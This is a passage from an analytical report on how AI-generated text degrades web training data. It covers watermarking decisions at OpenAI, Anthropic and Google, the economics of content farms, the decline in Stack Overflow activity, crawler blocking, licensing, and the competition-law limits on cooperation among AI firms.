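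These blocks do not remove copies from before 2022, but publishers can also ask an archive to delete what it holds. The more immediate loss is the independent capture, which proves what a page said on a given day. Without one, a developer training a model in 2030 who wants a news article from 2025 will have to trust the publisher's date and hope nobody has rewritten the text since.

The book purchases create a different problem when a company buys the only copy for sale, because the next company must then find a library willing to lend or scan one. Destroying one copy of a bestseller makes no difference to later buyers. Derek Walker, an Edinburgh bookseller quoted by Gizmodo, would not much regret the loss of one copy of an academic text if libraries held 75 of the 100 printed.

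The scan does not replace the lost copy for anyone else. Alsup noted that there was no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold its digital copies outside the company, so a firm that gave its scans to competitors or a data trustee could weaken its legal defence. For obscure printed books, unlike old web pages, the first buyers could therefore end up with training data that newcomers can't easily get.

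## How costs and gains divide among firms

An AI company that has scanned a million printed books loses less than its competitors when the web becomes worse training data. Restraint would also cost some firms more than others. Some of the businesses that publish the most synthetic text don't train models.

The table compares the main groups. Its entries are rough judgements, because few firms disclose how much text their tools generate or what private data they train on. Open-weight developers release their models for anyone to download.

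| Group | Synthetic text emitted | Ability to recognise it | Private data held | Gain from a cleaner web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large labs with consumer products | Very large, through their users | High for their own marked text; can afford detectors for the rest | Users' chats, licensed and scanned text | Moderate, because they can also filter |
| Smaller labs | Small | Depends on public detectors and datasets that others have cleaned | Little | Large for their size |
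| Open-weight developers | Unknown, because other people run the models | Low, because users can turn off a watermark | Varies | Large if they train mainly on public crawls |
| Platforms that own human conversation | Some, through their users' posts | Fairly high, because they also see how accounts behave | Very large | Mixed |
| Publishers | Some | High for their own pages | Archives | Mixed |
| Site builders | Large | High for text their own tools write | Customers' sites | Small |
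| Content farms | Large | High for their own pages | Little of value | None, or a loss |

Site builders and content farms often know which of their text is AI-generated, but they have little reason to disclose it. Platforms and publishers could profit from AI-generated text on other sites. If AI developers can't trust the open web, they will probably pay more for a forum's human conversations, provided the forum keeps chatbots out of its own threads.

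### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark for years before it used one. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that staff had argued about the watermark for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about a year. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the report's main passages, including an insider's remark that release was "just a matter of pressing a button".

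The Journal put the watermark's effectiveness at 99.9%, far above the 80% that OpenAI reported for 200-token passages in 2026. The two figures may come from passages of different lengths or tests with different false positive rates, and OpenAI may have changed the method in between.

OpenAI surveyed people about AI detection in April 2023, and Willison (2024) relays the results. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users thought cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Willison concluded that watermarking is ineffective while other capable models go unmarked, and that it puts any firm that adopts it at a disadvantage. The Decoder (2024) also gives business concerns as the likely reason for the delay.

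OpenAI could have lost less than 30% of its business. If the 30% of users had cut their use by a fifth, total use would have fallen by about 6%, assuming they were typical users. People also don't always do what they say in surveys. But the answer suggests that a firm could lose business if it alone used watermarks. It also suggests that if every firm used watermarks and one stopped, that firm could gain business, because the same users would have a reason to move to it.

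OpenAI gave different reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark could survive partial paraphrasing, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language. Even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. OpenAI had also put images, audio and video first because people generally considered them riskier.

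These are good objections to a public tool for catching students, but they matter much less for cleaning training data. A trainer that wrongly flags a human page loses one page out of billions and accuses nobody, and the pet-shop owner has little reason to run her article on rabbits through a second model to disguise its origin. None of the reasons OpenAI gave concerned training data, which suggests that the company put little value on a cleaner web, at least if it had to pay for it alone.

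The AI Act changed OpenAI's decision on text watermarking. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, presents the watermark as a response to the Act. According to Rijo, businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. That default could matter more for the web than the EU-only default for ChatGPT, because a firm that generates thousands of pages is more likely to use the programming interface than a chat window.

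Because Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, users outside Europe now face roughly the choice that OpenAI's survey described. Comparing usage before and after August 2026 could show whether many of them left Claude for a chatbot without a watermark, although new model releases would also affect usage.

### Google as search engine and model maker

Google trains models, runs a search engine and sells advertising on other people's websites. Model training and search both give it reasons to recognise synthetic pages, and one detector could serve both. But its advertising business earns money from some of those pages. In a study by He and Govindan, Google's advertising service, AdSense, appeared on 16.9% of mostly machine-written sites, compared with 12.1% of other sites. The study did not measure how much revenue Google earns from the machine-written sites.

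Google adopted a text watermark for Gemini in 2024, before any law required it to, even though its main rival was holding one back. Google may have done so because a search company has more use for recognising its own chatbot's text. Another possible reason is that many people use Gemini inside other Google products and would not switch over a watermark they can't see. Google's decision is evidence that the fear of losing users doesn't always stop a firm from watermarking.

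Search also gives Google access to pages that other AI companies can't easily get. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites. These files tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the sites completely blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. 8.9% blocked Google-Extended, the setting for Google's AI training, and 4.0% blocked Googlebot, which collects pages for search.

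At least 4.9% of the sites refused to let Google train on their pages but still let it fetch them for search. Few site owners can do without appearing in Google's results. Google could use these pages to work out which version of an article came first and which sites suddenly began publishing much faster, even if it keeps them out of its training data, whereas a new AI company has no search index to learn from.

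A firm that owns both a search engine and AI models doesn't necessarily keep machine-written sites out of its results. Microsoft owns Bing and develops AI, yet such sites were common in the Bing results that He and Govindan collected.

### Sites that earn from a single visit

He and Govindan also looked at how these sites make money, by examining the advertising, links and software of 10,070 mostly machine-written sites and 13,851 others. They had a language model sort the sites into categories. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics with an online appointment form. Personal and organisational sites were rarely machine-written.

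The machine-written sites made much less effort to keep their readers. 3.1% had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and 2.3% used newsletter services and similar tools, compared with 7.1%. Both gaps appeared within every category of site. He and Govindan conclude that these sites tend to earn money from one-off visits. An owner who expects each visitor only once loses little if a reader finds a bad article and may never return.

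The largest group with a shared AdSense account is the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites described earlier. Each covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per post and $1 per million tokens, generating all 290,000 posts would cost about $290. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand page views, one visit to each post would bring in $1,450 in total. Hosting costs extra, but almost any traffic makes such a site worthwhile.

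Shared ownership appears to be common. Sharing an AdSense account was about twice as common among machine-written sites as among other sites (17.3% compared with 8.8%). In another 270 groups, with 1,094 machine-written sites in all, the sites within each group ran on the same combination of software. This is weaker evidence of shared ownership, because one web agency can build similar sites for many clients. However, the 32 sites in one group also had the same source code. They had no advertisements and linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links that raise their search rankings, so their owner may not have cared whether anyone read the articles.

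Choosing older sites for training data does little to keep out machine-written text. Two thirds of the machine-written sites in the Bing sample had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023, but about a third of those had been unused or inactive in the years before ChatGPT. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

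Content farms don't train models, so they gain nothing from cleaner training data, and an appeal to their self-interest in protecting it would fail. Search engines and advertising companies have more influence over them. Google could cut off the advertising income of all 18 recipe and lifestyle sites by closing one account, though it would lose its share of that income.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

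Contamination also depends on how much people write. The best causal evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a programming forum where activity fell after ChatGPT's release. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four other forums. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available, and two were for advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT handled poorly at the time.

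The study applied a difference-in-differences design to weekly questions and answers from January 2022 to May 2023, subtracting the change on the comparison forums from the change on Stack Overflow. Relative to the other forums, activity on Stack Overflow averaged 15% lower over the first six months and was about 25% lower by the end of them. Without this adjustment, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000.

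Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT anyway, and some mathematicians used it, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat their 25% estimate as a lower bound. The estimate could still be too high if something else reduced activity on Stack Overflow alone in those months. Activity there had been falling since at least 2016, but by only about 7,000 weekly posts a year.

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) uses a different comparison for visits to Stack Overflow. Its "synthetic control" combines the traffic of other popular websites to closely match Stack Overflow's traffic before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer visitors a day than this control predicted, a loss of around 12%. The number of questions on its 50 most popular topics also fell compared with the same months a year earlier.

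Burtch and colleagues found no such decline in Reddit communities on the same subjects. They suggest that people go to Reddit partly for company, which a chatbot can't replace as well as it can an answer about code. But their data ends in March 2023, only three and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

The two teams disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found that the loss was concentrated among newer accounts and that the remaining questions were more complex, judging by how many long words they contained. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls among novices and experts, and little change in the votes that posts received. They may disagree partly because they measured experience differently. The first team used the age of the accounts that asked questions, while the second counted the earlier posts of everyone who asked or answered, and someone with an old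 account may have hardly ever posted.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* suggests instead that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. The decline on Stack Overflow fits both explanations, and data from one platform can't settle the question. Both are equally bad for a firm that trains models but can't access those chats and wikis, because neither leaves public pages to collect.

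Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that a leading AI firm could learn from its users' chats while its competitors lose the public posts that those chats replaced. Chats are an imperfect substitute for those posts as training data. Other programmers don't vote on or correct the answers, as they do on a forum, and a programmer who fixes a bug may close the window without reporting what worked.

### Sites that close to crawlers

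Some of the writing that people still publish is no longer available for training AI models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites blocked GPTBot, more than twice the rate among the top million. Of the top million, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Compliance with these blocks is voluntary, but two 2025 studies they cite found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed them. Firms that comply therefore lose text that a competitor can take by ignoring the blocks.

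The blocks are also concentrated among the sites that a trainer would most like to keep. Among 3,668 news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. More than 14% of news and politics sites in general blocked it, compared with 4.0% of shopping sites.

Suppose 25 of 100 pages are synthetic, and sites block a crawler from 14% of the human pages and 4% of the synthetic ones. The crawler can then reach 64.5 human pages and 24 synthetic ones, so the synthetic share of what it collects rises modestly, from 25% to 27.1%. Nobody has measured the two blocking rates. Losing particular sources could matter more than the change in the share.

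Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that high-factual news sources supplied 0.46% of the tokens in a 2020 part of FineWeb and 0.26% in one from 2025. They did not separate the effect of blocking from other changes in the web or in Common Crawl. They also used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to test whether FineWeb's educational quality had fallen, and found that it had risen slightly, with 8.3% of text passing the classifier's threshold before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the classifier favours chatbot prose, synthetic text could account for part of the rise.

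### Whether licences pay for new writing

AI companies can pay for access to text they are otherwise not allowed to crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name several newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, The Times and Le Monde, that allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others. They link these exceptions to licensing agreements. An old archive could be delivered once, so continued access suggests that the deals also cover new articles. These may be worth more to OpenAI for answering questions about the news than for training.

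A licence encourages new writing only if the payment depends on that writing. A publisher paid a fixed sum for its archive receives the same amount whether it hires another reporter or dismisses one. Stack Overflow had about 58 million posts when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues collected their data, and people were adding around 40,000 a week. At that rate, a year's new posts equal less than 4% of the collection. If a buyer valued every post equally, almost all of a licence fee would be for existing text.

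A newer forum post is probably worth more to an AI company than an older one, because it covers newer software. But the forum's owner usually receives the licensing fee, while the people who answer questions are unpaid. Burtch and colleagues warn that falling participation could undermine long-term licensing agreements between AI companies and online communities. The AI company would keep paying for new posts while its own product helped reduce their number.

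AI companies also pay too little for books to fund much new writing. If ten of them each paid the $10 that the publisher Packt was offered for a book, the total would be $100, which is welcome extra income from an existing book but too little to make anyone write a new one. On this evidence, licences mostly reward owners of existing work. The clearest exceptions are news contracts that a publisher would lose if it stopped reporting.

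### What firms could do together

The simplest form of cooperation would be a shared filter for web crawls. Common Crawl, for example, could run a detector on each page and publish the score with the text. He and Govindan's detector cost about a fiftieth of a cent per page to run, so scoring the roughly 1.2 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl with enough text to score would cost about $250,000. A better detector of similar size should cost about the same.

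One large lab could afford to score web pages and publish the scores on its own. But it would be giving the scores to every competitor, and it would gain almost nothing itself if it already had a good filter. Smaller labs would gain the most, so a group of them, or a charitable funder, is a more likely sponsor than the richest firms. Publishing the scores would also let a content farm see which of its pages had passed and write more like them.

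Labs could shorten the period in which a new model's output goes undetected by giving detector companies text from the model before its release. These companies can already buy text from a model once it is released, but they can't buy a representative sample of what real users ask for. Labs could provide one, but only with great care for users' privacy.

Firms have gone furthest in sharing watermarks for images and audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that OpenAI would put Google's SynthID watermark in its images, and a July update extended this to audio. Close rivals can thus agree on a common method. For text, OpenAI built its own watermark, which it says did at least as well as SynthID in its tests. This burdens model trainers, who need a separate detection test for each firm's text.

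Some people would still try to remove a joint watermark. InfoQ (2026) reports that when text watermarks were introduced, open-source developers responded with countermeasures within hours. This is a serious weakness for catching deception, but it matters less for filtering training data as long as most people leave the watermark in place.

Paying for human text is the hardest kind of cooperation to sustain. Suppose ten labs set up a fund that pays programmers to write public answers about new software. Every lab can train on the answers, including any that refuses to contribute. An exclusive licence solves this problem by restricting the text to the firm that pays, but everyone else loses access. As a compromise, the fund could give contributors the answers a year before publishing them, so that they get something for their money and the public pool still grows.

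### Who would defect, and what competition law allows

Small firms are the most tempted to leave a watermarking agreement. Suppose every chatbot watermarks its text, 30% of users dislike this, and a tenth of those would move to an unmarked rival. A lab with 2% of the market that dropped its watermark would gain nearly three percentage points and more than double in size. A lab with half the market would gain only 1.5 points, or 3% more users. The small lab's output would also do little harm to its own training data.

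Open-weight developers might defect from a watermarking agreement without deciding to, because their users can remove the watermarking step. Site builders' customers want text that search engines and readers will accept as human. Firms with plenty of private conversation data are the most likely to drop out of a scheme to pay for writing.

Agreements among rivals must also comply with competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, outright and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Article 101 of the EU treaty exempts agreements that bring technical or economic progress, provided consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains.

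An open watermark standard that any firm can adopt or ignore has a good chance of passing these tests, and so does a shared detector available to everyone on equal terms. An agreement to refuse bulk article-writing jobs would be much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they sell. Labs that agreed on a maximum price to pay for human writing would be forming a buyers' cartel, which the law treats about as harshly as a sellers' cartel.

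The law is therefore most tolerant of cooperation that needs no enforcement. Each member of a watermarking agreement could stop marking its text if the others stopped, and this threat held the four-firm coalition together in the earlier game. But if the members jointly cut off a site builder for removing watermarks, a court might treat this as an unlawful boycott. A legal mandate largely avoids this problem because each firm would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its rivals. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such a mandate.

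### Whether large labs need to cooperate at all

Some large labs may be able to handle synthetic text on their own. They can filter out most of it, reuse old crawls, buy and scan books, license news and learn from their own users. Their models have kept improving so far. On this view, cleaning contaminated data is a routine expense, and a lab that pays it has no reason to share the cleaned data.

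The labs' conduct fits this view fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic began marking text because a law required it. A firm that expected serious damage from its own output would probably have wanted to recognise that output in its crawls, even with an imperfect watermark. But firms can underestimate a slow loss of rare knowledge, especially if their benchmarks don't measure it.

The argument is stronger for removing synthetic text than for replacing human text, because a filter can't supply a forum discussion that nobody had. Axios quotes Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asking what will fuel models "if we stop creating knowledge that is independent of these models". Labs can generate some of that knowledge themselves where a computer can check the result, but this method can't supply first-hand observations, such as what a rabbit breeder saw in her hutches last winter.

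University groups and new companies can't rely on private data, because they have little of it. If the large labs are right that they can protect themselves, the firms whose tools write much of the web's synthetic text have little private reason to pay for a cleaner web, and the groups that would gain most from it can do little to bring it about.
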